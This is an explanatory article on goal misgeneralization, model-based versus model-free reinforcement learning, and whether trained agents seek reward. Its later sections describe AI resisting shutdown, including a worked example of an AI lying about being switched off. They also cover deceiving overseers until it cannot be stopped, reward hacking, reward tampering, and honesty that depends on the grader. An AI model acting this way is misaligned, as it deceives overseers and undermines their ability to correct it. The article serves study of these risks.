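A toy example in *Goal Misgeneralization* shows such an error. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by finding weights for cost, number of stops and flying at night that explain her past choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3. She once chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. Her weights give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13, which explains her choice. But the weights 1, −5 and 2 also explain it, with scores of 9, 1 and 3. An assistant with the second set has correctly learned that Alice dislikes stops, but it also favors high prices and night flights. Given two non-stop flights, it will choose an expensive one at night over a cheap one by day. Anyone who reads the three weights can find the mistake and correct it.

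In an actor-critic agent, the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value function) can learn different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun critic gave high values to frames near the end of a level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall and the actor to move right, and neither had learned to seek the coin. Only the actor chooses actions at test time, so correcting the critic would not change the agent's behavior until the actor had trained on the corrected values.

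The actor has no separate component for its goal. The goal is somewhere in the weights that turn pixels into actions, along with the skills for jumping and dodging. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, examined the internal state of a PPO agent on CoinRun, and their results suggest that it does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent would have to learn to detect coins before anyone could redirect it towards them. Training a planner's model to predict future images encourages it at least somewhat to represent the coin, even if the planner's reward model ignores it. That might make a planner easier to repair, unless researchers also learn to find and edit goals inside policy networks.

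### Better predictions in the service of a wrong goal

Ngo and colleagues use this separation of components to argue that improving a planner can backfire. A more accurate transition model normally makes the planner less likely to fail through incompetence, but it also makes the planner better at reaching the wrong goal if the reward model is biased.

A hypothetical delivery robot was trained to bring parcels to a clinic that always had a red door, and its reward model learned to give a high score for arriving at a red door. The clinic has since painted its door blue, and a nearby warehouse has a red one, so the planner always chooses a route to the warehouse. With a rough transition model, the robot reaches the warehouse with probability 0.6 and otherwise gets stuck on the way. When its engineers improve the transition model, the chance that the parcel ends up in the warehouse rises to 0.95,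 while the chance that it reaches the clinic remains 0.

More realistically, the reward model would be wrong only some of the time. Let $b$ be the probability that the planner picks a wrong target and $c$ the probability that it carries out its plan, and suppose that the two are independent. Then

$$P(\text{wrong target reached}) = b\,c, \qquad P(\text{right target reached}) = (1-b)\,c$$

With $b = 0.2$, raising $c$ from 0.6 to 0.95 increases the chance of a wrong delivery from 0.12 to 0.19 and that of a correct one from 0.48 to 0.76. If getting stuck does no harm, the improvement is harmful overall only when a wrong delivery is more than four times as bad as a correct one is good. That seems unlikely for parcels, but if an agent could do irreversible damage, even a small $b$ could be enough to make the improvement harmful overall.

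The argument is sound, but Ngo and colleagues give no experiment that measures the effect in a planner. It also applies to model-free agents. For example, a CoinRun agent that gets better at jumping over pits will reach the wrong end of the level more often, and the sphere agent did its damage by navigating skilfully. A planner with separate components differs in that engineers can improve its predictions without changing its goal. Ngo and colleagues call such planners a useful source of intuition and then extend the discussion to model-free policies.

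### The right goal with a broken model

A planner can also fail in the opposite way, with a correct goal but a model that stops working when the goal changes. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AnyGoal*. They trained world models on recordings of experts doing four tasks, then used the models to plan for eight new tasks in the same environments. In one of the original tasks, Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a fixed position. In one of the new tasks, Avoid-T, the agent has to move to a corner without touching the block, which requires only ordinary movement.

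The planner received the goal state each time, so it had no reward model that could be wrong. It tried 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 whose predicted end states were closest to the goal, generated new sequences similar to those, and repeated this for 30 rounds. The physics stayed the same, and the researchers checked that each position and each action was individually familiar from training, so that only the combinations were new.

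The table gives the percentage of successful episodes for three models that work from images and one that receives the true positions of everything relevant. LeWM learns its own image features. SMWM does too, and also has to infer the action taken between two consecutive states. DINO-WM uses fixed features from a large pretrained network.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | True positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
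| Push-T (original) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid the block | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Turn the block round and stack it on the target | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |
| Insert a peg (original) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Move around the box without touching the peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 92.0 |
| Extract the peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |

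Part of the explanation lies in the recordings. An expert at Push-T who is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Write $\pi(s)$ for the action the expert takes in state $s$ and $T(s,a)$ for the true next state. A model could then learn

$$\hat{T}(s,a) = T(s,\pi(s))$$

which ignores the action $a$ and predicts whatever would happen if the expert were in charge. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, this model makes no errors on the training data. It is useless for planning, because it predicts the same result for every action. Nam and colleagues replaced the recorded actions with others and measured how much the models' internal predictions changed. The change was smaller in regions where the experts' behaviour was most predictable, as one would expect if the models had partly learned to ignore the action. SMWM's extra training task forces it to keep information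 about actions, which may be why it coped with Avoid-T. It did not help with stacking, where SMWM did worst of the four.

The model with true positions did not have to interpret images, so its failures came from its learned dynamics. It had no trouble when the agent only had to move through free space, so LeWM's failure on Avoid-T probably has a lot to do with how LeWM represents images. But the model with true positions did worse than on the original task whenever the agent had to handle an object in a new way.

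A planner that is given its goal can still make errors about it. When the model works from images, the planner measures distance to the goal in image features or raw pixels, depending on what the model predicts, and a wrong state can look close by either measure. Results from a navigation task tentatively suggest that this can cause failures even when predictions are accurate. The prediction error of DriftWorld, a model that predicts pixels, was about 1% as large on the new routes as on the original task, yet its success rate fell from 90% to 73.3%.

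World models also fail when the goal stays the same. According to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), planning success drops sharply for most models after even mild changes in appearance. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained the models of two agents, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one version of a four-room maze and measured their prediction errors in other versions without further training. The errors depended strongly on the format of the observations.

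In some planners, goal errors and capability errors are hard to separate even in principle. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that imagine a target state and then work out how to reach it. Such an agent may pursue a target it can never reach. It then has a bad goal because it misjudged its own abilities. The thesis argues that a component that learns to reject unreachable targets therefore reduces both kinds of error.

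### Causes and remedies

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions that are necessary for goal misgeneralization, though neither is sufficient. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with reward in training but not afterwards. Which goal an agent learns depends on what its network and algorithm pick up most easily, and a proxy is often simpler or more frequent than the real goal. Keys, for example, turn up more often than opened chests. This account does not mention a transition model. A planner's reward model learns from the same ambiguous rewards as a policy does, so one would expect it to face the same problem.

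The most reliable remedy so far is to include training situations that separate the goal from the proxy. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agent sought the coin far more reliably. In Shah and colleagues' replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But it is hard to know in advance what to vary. For example, nobody training a scheduling assistant in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic.

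*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates the search for such situations. Its method concentrates training on situations with high regret, where the agent gets much less reward than it could. An agent that always runs right has high regret on levels with the coin on the left, so it would train on more of those. The paper shows that choosing the situations with the lowest expected reward can fail when some situations offer little reward even to the best agent. Training then concentrates on those situations, which do nothing to separate the goal from the proxy.

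Another approach is to keep several candidate goals. Armstrong and colleagues had an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels in which the coin had been moved, without any rewards, and compare what it saw with its training data. Their proprietary algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by picking one of two pictures, which provides a single bit of information. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the problem is solvable, which seems premature because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins in the one game they tested. The result does show that it is useful to represent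 the goal separately, in a form people can inspect, and an agent can do that without a transition model.

Trinh and Nguyen let a PPO agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This consistently improved its performance, but with methods that relied on its internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. This is probably because an agent that does not represent the coin can hardly notice that it has moved.

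### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have put model-based and model-free agents through the same CoinRun-style shift and counted how often each pursues the wrong goal. Two studies come fairly close. In the grid-world experiment by Wan and colleagues, a model-free agent kept heading for its old target after the reward there had dropped, while two of the three model-based agents mostly moved back and forth. The model-free agent's behaviour looks more like competent pursuit of the wrong goal. But its old target had been the right one until the researchers changed the rewards, and all the agents went on learning from the new rewards. In goal misgeneralization, the intended goal stays the same and the agent has learned a different one from the start.

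*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared model-free methods with planning on recorded data that contained no rewards. Planning with a learned model generalized better to new layouts and needed less data, while the model-free methods did best when good data were plentiful. These results are useful evidence about skills, but they don't show which kind of agent is more likely to infer a wrong goal from its rewards, because the data contained none.

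A direct test could train three agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. The first would learn with PPO. The second, like Dreamer, would use a learned model to train its policy but not to choose actions. The third, like PlaNet, would search with learned transition and reward models at every step. All three should have similar image-processing networks and reach the same success rate on ordinary levels, since otherwise a difference in skill could be mistaken for a difference in goals. The researchers would then stop all learning, move the coins, and count how often each agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, or dies on the way. Repeating the test with invisible coins would show how many coins each agent collects by accident. The researchers could also repeat the training with 1%, 2% and 5% of the coins in random places to see how much evidence each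 agent needs to learn the right goal.

The researchers could also replace the planner's reward model with the game's true reward, its transition model with the game itself, or both. If the true reward alone sends the planner to the coin, its goal was wrong. If it also needs the game itself, its predictions were wrong too, which is quite possible for a model that has only seen coins beside a wall. Keeping a biased reward model fixed while the transition model improves would test Ngo and colleagues' argument directly. Each agent would need many training runs, because when two goals fit the training data equally well, a network's random starting weights can decide which one it learns.

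## Whether model-based agents seek reward and model-free agents do not

The agents in CoinRun learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. An agent might also learn to pursue the reward itself. For example, if its trainer gave rewards by pressing a button, the agent might seize the button and neglect its task. Many people who worried about AI risk expected reinforcement learning to produce such agents almost by definition, since textbooks describe the agent as maximizing reward.

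In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) disputed the assumption that reinforcement learning agents seek reward. The argument that followed was partly about the difference between model-based and model-free algorithms. A model-based planner searches for actions with high predicted reward, so it seems bound to pursue reward. A policy gradient method, which is model-free, uses reward only to adjust the policy, and the policy may never represent reward.

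### Where reward enters a policy gradient

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the policy network. After each episode, the simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, changes them by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely in that state. The update multiplies this gradient by $G_t$, the total discounted reward that followed the action. The size of $G_t$ sets how far the weights move, and a negative total reverses the direction. Actor-critic methods such as PPO replace $G_t$ with the difference between the outcome and the critic's estimate. In each version reward acts as a multiplier during training. The policy does not have to predict reward, and does not receive it as an input unless the designer adds it.

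In Turner's example, a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Suppose the robot uses the bin 40% of the time, stands idle 59% of the time and presses the button itself 1% of the time. On one turn it uses the bin and earns a reward of 1. If the policy stores one adjustable number per action and the learning rate is 1, the update raises the probability of using the bin to 68% and lowers that of pressing the button to 0.9%. Pressing the button might have earned 100, but that reward doesn't affect the update because the robot did not press it. A planner whose model included the reward of 100 would press the button on its first turn.

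The protection lasts only until the robot presses the button by accident. A single update would then make further presses nearly certain. If the chance of an accidental press is 1% each turn, the chance of at least one in 100 turns is 63%. Turner advises keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing it would do.

### Why reward need not become the goal

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent could meet this definition without representing reward internally. Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning will not normally make reward an agent's main goal.

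The argument starts with what an update can strengthen. Someone who goes out for pizza may be thinking that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see friends. If the pizza is good, reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, and none of them has to be about reward. Somebody who was thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry" would have that thought strengthened instead, and could end up pursuing reward for its own sake. But a cleaning robot early in training has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. (Turner later corrected the essay's original wording, which had said that policy gradients strengthen whatever computations came before the reward. This is not true in general, and the revised version speaks of making certain actions more likely in certain situations.)

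Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this does not show they seek it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training cannot favour seeking reward over seeking red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but few people make fitness their goal.

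This answer works less well when the reward is faulty. Suppose the trainer sometimes presses the button by mistake for a bag that only looks full. A robot that pursues clean rooms misses some of these rewards, while one that pursues button presses can collect them all, so training favours the second. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made the related point that valuing the reward signal itself is consistent with any history of rewards.

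Turner also expects an agent to protect its early goals. A robot that cares about tidy rooms and understands the button would predict that pressing the button leads to further training, which would make the robot care about the button and leave the rooms untidy. It would therefore not press the button. This part of the argument requires an agent that can predict the consequences of its actions, so it applies better to planners than to policies that only react.

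In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. But the essay also says that its key lessons probably hold for model-based agents, except AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but thinks that no practical training method produces anything like it.

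### Does AlphaZero pursue reward?

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who debated the essay with Turner online, objected that this exception covers the agents that matter. Tree search looks for the moves that lead to the most reward, and with enough search it finds them. On this view, the neural network in AlphaZero is only a cache that saves search time, and longer searches correct its mistakes. Go programs with tree search gave up territory to make victory safer when they were ahead, and took large risks when they were behind. An agent that pursued reward would play this way, because the programs' reward depended only on winning, not on the margin. The example doesn't show whether the behavior came from search or from learned values, though, because a network trained on wins and losses could learn the same preference.

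Turner conceded that a search over the true reward pursues reward, but denied that AlphaZero as a whole does. Its search scores most positions with a learned value function, which might have come to favour something that accompanied winning in the past, such as capturing pieces. In the comments on a later essay, *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong*, Turner proposed calling a model-based agent "reward-driven" if it is effective and most of its optimization comes from the search itself rather than from the values at the end of the search. Turner argued that AlphaZero would fail this test because it still played extremely well with its search switched off.

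The two positions are easier to compare with the score that a search $k$ steps deep gives to a line of play:

$$\underbrace{\hat{r}_1 + \gamma \hat{r}_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\hat{r}_k}_{\text{predicted rewards}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^k\, \hat{V}(s_k)}_{\text{learned value}}$$

In Go, the only reward comes at the end of the game. If a program searches 20 moves ahead with 100 moves left, every reward it predicts is 0, so it chooses its move using the learned value. In the last 20 moves, the search can reach the end of the game, and wherever it does, the program uses the result instead of the learned value. Branwen is right about unlimited search, but when a program has a fixed search budget, a bias in its value function can still affect its moves for most of the game.

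Even a perfect search in AlphaZero would pursue only wins at Go, because its model contains only board positions and cannot represent changing the score in the computer's memory. A planner with a broader model could consider such a plan, and its choice would depend on what its reward model had learned. For example, two robots that plan might both have seen their trainer press a reward button every time rubbish went into the bin. One predicts reward from the rubbish and the other from the button, and their predictions agree throughout training. If the trainer then leaves the button within reach, the first robot keeps cleaning and the second presses the button. This is another case in which training leaves the goal ambiguous. Both robots plan to maximize predicted reward, so knowing that an agent plans is not enough to predict whether it will tamper with its reward.

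### When a model-free algorithm trains a reward seeker

Branwen also argued that Turner's conclusion could fail even for policy gradients, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that learns in a model-based way, as Wang and colleagues' recurrent network appeared to do. In Branwen's example, only one of two levers gives reward. If the experimenter stops training and switches which lever gives reward, a simple network without memory keeps pulling the old one. A recurrent network trained on many such switches might pull the old lever five times without reward and then change to the other. In Branwen's view, this network pursues reward even though the algorithm that trained it had no model.

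But the lever task cannot show whether an agent meets Turner's definition, because the only thing to do in it is collect reward. A test would have to make the agent choose between reward and a separate task. Even an agent that receives reward as an input may not choose it. The sphere-visiting agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* also received its rewards as an input, and it kept following the wrong partner while those rewards were negative.

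### Byrnes's threat model

Byrnes thinks the greatest danger comes from a future type of AI that he calls "brain-like AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes it as a yet-to-be-invented kind of actor-critic model-based agent and compares its safety profile to that of MuZero, which plans with a learned model, more than to that of language models. *My AGI Threat Model* gives the parts of such an agent, and the later essays explain why Byrnes expects it to turn against people:

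1. The agent learns a world model and keeps updating it during use.
2. A reward function, written in computer code, scores what happens. Byrnes expects many developers to use something simple, such as a reward for correct answers to maths problems.
3. A value function learns from these rewards how much to value the concepts in the world model.
4. A planner looks for actions that the world model predicts will bring about highly valued things.
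5. Some of the learned values differ from what the developers wanted.
6. The planner finds that staying switched on, making copies of itself and gaining power would help to achieve them.
7. If people would stop it from doing this openly, the planner finds that it should behave well until they no longer can.

Byrnes gives several reasons for step 5. Rewards may be ambiguous, as they were for the two robots with the button. The agent may also credit the wrong cause, as the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett did when she felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, then later found that she was coming down with flu. And values can shift when the world model changes. An agent that wants to do "what the programmer wants" may start by assuming that the programmer's wishes are consistent, then learn enough psychology to find that they conflict, and what it will pursue after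 that is hard to predict.

The value function also assigns value to things that the reward function never scores. People can like or dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, although the brain's reward function doesn't measure the size of the universe. Byrnes therefore agrees with Turner that an agent's goals need not match its reward. In this threat model, an agent can be dangerous without wanting reward.

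Whether an AI chooses a harmful plan can depend on exactly what its value function penalizes. In one of Byrnes's examples, a programmer who wants to solve climate change builds an AI to do whatever the programmer wants, but the AI comes to value solving climate change for its own sake. Suppose a solution is worth 1 to the AI, and the programmer decides to switch it off. The AI's model predicts a 10% chance of a solution if it complies, and 60% if it lies about having stopped and secretly keeps a copy running. The developers punished lies during training, so its value function also contains a penalty of 1. If the penalty applies to lying, the deceptive plan scores 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. Complying scores 0.1, so the AI complies. If the penalty applies to being caught lying, and the chance of being caught is 20%, the deceptive plan scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the AI lies.

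Developers can punish only the lies they detect, so a penalty for getting caught lying fits the training record at least as well as a penalty for lying. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), in which ASI means artificial superintelligence, calls algorithms of this kind "ruthless-ifiers". Byrnes argues there that they turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", and turn a reward for making someone happy into a search for whatever makes happiness most certain, such as drugging the person by force.

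Step 6 is less secure than the description of the agent's parts. Byrnes reasons that most concepts in a world model, even a word picked at random from the dictionary, refer to something an agent could in principle make more of or make more certain without limit. But an agent's values aren't picked at random, and some may forbid deception or call for leaving people in control. Byrnes replies that one value can overpower the others. For example, someone who likes sweets but wants to be healthy can wait until the craving is weak and throw all the sweets away.

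People are also a problem for the argument. Byrnes thinks the human brain is a model-based reinforcement learner, yet most people are not ruthless. Byrnes explains this by saying that evolution built social instincts into the brain's reward function, and nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent in code. If so, whether a planner becomes ruthless depends heavily on its reward function, and we cannot predict it just from knowing that the planner is model-based. Existing planners provide little evidence either way. Wan and colleagues found that PlaNet and DreamerV2 could not adjust properly after one reward changed, so neither is close to being the agent described in steps 6 and 7.

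### Acting for consequences without a model

A model-free agent can also act for the sake of consequences, because its Q-values include reward that arrives much later. Suppose an action gives a reward of −1 now and 10 after 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later reward is worth about 6.05 now, so the action is worthwhile. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth only about 0.05, and the agent does better not to take the action. An agent with a long horizon can therefore learn to accept a small loss now for a larger reward later, and it could also learn to disable its off-switch if doing so led to more reward during training.

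A model-free agent would usually need relevant experience before it learned to disable the switch. A Q-learner with a table has to try disabling the switch itself, and one with a network has to try something similar enough to generalize from. A planner can work out that the switch would prevent it from reaching its goal and disable it on the first attempt, so developers may get no warning from earlier, clumsier attempts. But this advantage comes from planning, which model-free training can also produce. The Sokoban agents learned to plan this way, though only about boxes and walls.

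Byrnes's 2026 essay groups the two kinds of algorithm together, and its most important distinction is between consequentialism and imitation. Byrnes asks how an AI could manage something as difficult as founding and running a company for years, and sees two possible answers. One is consequentialism, which Byrnes defines as having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both produce it. The other is imitating people, which Byrnes thinks gives language models nearly all their abilities and makes them much less ruthless.

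*Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with invented probabilities of a network producing a difficult proof. The probability is $10^{-50}$ for a random network, 0.1% for one trained to predict human text, and 1% after further training on human or AI feedback. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then raises it to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, about 95% of the improvement comes from predicting text. Yet Byrnes expects the reinforcement learning stage to make language models more dangerous, because it rewards success by any means, including cheating. In 2025 Byrnes cited reports from heavy users that the newer reasoning models lied and cheated much more than their predecessors.

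A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that reinforcement learning might produce consequentialists with roughly human goals, since it starts from a network that imitates people. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks that only judging ideas by their consequences would work reliably, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever the models had learned from people. The argument may be correct about such a long period, but it gives little indication of how much reinforcement learning it would take to displace human-like behaviour.

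### What counts as seeking reward

Developers generally use policy gradient methods for the reinforcement learning stage of language model training, so these models are a test of Turner's original claim. The models often exploit their rewards. For example, a model asked to write a function that passes a set of tests may write the expected answers into the code.

Turner's follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that this behaviour does not contradict the 2022 claim. "Reward hacking" can mean finding an unintended way to score well, as with the tests, or trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function. Turner says nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* instead distinguishes behaviour that training reinforced because the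 reward function was faulty from cheating on a task set in the prompt. A model can do either without the other. For example, it might learn to flatter users because of a faulty reward and still do every coding task honestly.

Turner's best evidence on tampering is an Anthropic experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which researchers tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This fits Turner's prediction that tampering would be rare, although even a rare action could matter in a system that makes millions of decisions.

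Turner now considers reward seeking more likely than he did in 2022, and has withdrawn one of his arguments against it. He had argued that the cleaning robot had no concept of reward early in training, so rewards could not strengthen thoughts about reward. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Some of that text describes clever AIs as trying to maximize reward, and the model may come to behave that way. Still, what a model writes in its reasoning is weak evidence of its goals. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be using shorthand for doing well, imitating how people write about AI, seeking reward as a means to some other goal, or seeking reward for its own sake.

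### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), researchers at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, changed a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a program that marks its answers in training. This method avoids relying on what models write.

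The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a feature $f$, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python), while another authority prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy they reversed the two preferences. The authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. The researchers then counted how often each copy used list comprehensions rather than loops:

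$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{authority prefers } f)$$

A model that follows the grader might use list comprehensions 80% of the time in the first copy and 20% in the second, a gap of 60 percentage points. One that follows the other authority would have a negative gap. If the documents only primed the model to use list comprehensions, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near 0.

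Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over three features of coding style, the grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and changed less. The growth in the grader gap is therefore probably not just a result of later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, since that should have increased the other gaps too.

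The effect also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete its task only by using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Some documents implied that graders reward completing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others implied the reverse. The early checkpoint behaved similarly in both conditions, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model like this could score well on an honesty test only because it thinks the test rewards honesty.

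Training a model to cheat had a similar effect on choices that involved no cheating. The AI safety organization Redwood Research had trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, to exploit their rewards. For list comprehensions, the average grader gap of gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. The gap of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating less thoroughly. So training a model to hack rewards can make it attend more to the grader in general, but the size of the effect varies between models.

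The method passed a further check. The researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks each copy favoured the authority it had learned to please. However, this direct training probably made the preferences easier to detect than ones that emerge during ordinary training. The o3 results also come from a single run.

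Other evidence suggests the same. One evaluation asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this and answered 4. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic used a monitor that reads Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also reported that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this sometimes affected its behaviour.

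### How the predictions fared

Nobody in the dispute forecast these exact measurements, but their arguments imply different results.

| Argument | Should the grader gap grow during reinforcement learning? | Should models tamper with their reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2022 | No | Rarely |
| Turner's follow-up | Possibly, since models already know about reward | Rarely |
| Branwen | Yes, in capable models | Yes, if they understand how and it pays |
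| Byrnes, 2025 | Probably, as success counts for more and imitation for less | Rarely, while imitation dominates |
| Observed | Yes, in one run of o3 | In 8 of 33,000 trials with a Claude model |

The growing gap is a problem for Turner's 2022 argument. The model that answered 4 chose reward over its task, as in Turner's definition, although one answer doesn't show that it would do so reliably. The result fits Branwen's and Byrnes's views better, but it doesn't show that o3 plans or understands how its grader works. A model could have learned a simple habit of doing whatever a text says graders like. The rare tampering is evidence against the simplest reading of Branwen's view, though those trials used an older, less capable model than the ones that now reason about their graders.

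Turner has since published a stricter prediction. It would be wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that both chose reward over its task more than 70% of the time in varied situations and tried to influence the reward signal. The grader gap does not meet the second condition, because a model can follow a grader's preferences without interfering with the grader.

The gap also does not establish why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it for another purpose, such as preventing changes to its goals. The second motive would be closer to Byrnes's threat model, in which the agent behaves well only while people can still correct it. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the model in a situation where the grader's approval no longer helps its other goals, and the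 model would have to believe that it was in such a situation.

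## How language model agents fit the two categories

In a language model agent, a language model chooses actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Developers build such agents from models like o3, whose attention to its grader grew as it trained on reward. That training is generally model-free, but this alone does not make the agents model-free. The network gained most of its knowledge by predicting text, it can deliberate in writing before it acts, and some developers add a separate search procedure.

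### What each stage adds

Pretraining comes first. A network with weights $\theta$ reads an enormous amount of text and adjusts its weights to lower the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, a word or piece of a word. No reward is involved, so pretraining is neither a model-based nor a model-free reinforcement learning algorithm. It does teach the network about consequences. To continue "she dropped the glass on the stone floor and it", the network needs to know what happens to dropped glasses. The same objective also teaches it what people tend to do, because text is full of decisions. One network therefore learns a rough transition function and a rough policy together, and nothing in the loss keeps them apart. It could also share a weakness with the world models that Nam and colleagues trained on expert recordings: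 if people seldom write about foolish actions, the network has little evidence about where those lead.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common training recipe, in which developers first fine-tune the model on long written solutions and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for answers that a program can check. The policy gradient update treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. It has no term for predicting what the environment returns, such as the output of a command, so any improvement in that prediction is a by-product.

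This stage may mostly draw out abilities the model already had. Pachocki (2026) recalls in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI got its first results with such training in mid-2023, when it unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. Evidence on how far the new skills transfer is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* cites one study in which reinforcement learning on mathematics carried over to other subjects better than supervised fine-tuning did, and another in which transfer was uneven and rarer tasks needed extra training data.

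Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model writes before it acts and then reads as part of its input. It can be planning in the full sense. A model that writes "left is a dead end, down reaches the exit in six moves, so down" has considered two options, predicted where each leads and chosen between them. Every extra token also gives the network another pass through its layers, so it can do longer calculations than one pass allows.

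A developer can also add a search procedure that proposes several actions, runs each through a simulator and picks the best. A coding agent comes close to this if it tries several edits on copies of a project and keeps the one that passes the tests. Each copy works as an almost perfect model of the project, even if the network doesn't predict what the edits will do.

| Stage | What it adds in prediction | What it adds in planning |
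|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Knowledge of consequences, mixed with knowledge of what people do | Possibly some look-ahead within the network |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing directly | Makes successful ways of reasoning and acting more likely |
| Written reasoning | Predictions in words | Comparison of options at the time of the decision |
| Added simulator and search | An explicit predictive component | An explicit search, as good as its simulator |

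Suppose a user tells a coding agent that the project's tests are broken and pass everything. The agent can immediately use this information in its written reasoning and look for another way to check the code. But training may have rewarded it thousands of times for running the tests and stopping when they pass, so it may still do that, much as an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever. If a search procedure also scores edits by those tests, it will accept bad edits however well the network understands the code. "Model-free" accurately describes the reinforcement learning stage and "model-based" the added search, but the user can't predict from either label how this agent will respond.

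### Language models in the two-step task

Psychologists have also tried to classify language models by their choices. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) turned the two-step task into text for GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 first chose a spaceship to planet X or planet Y, where aliens traded treasure or junk. The researchers added each result to the prompt and ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each. After a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its first choice if it had found treasure and more likely if it had found junk. A planner shows the same pattern, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 relied on a model-based approach.

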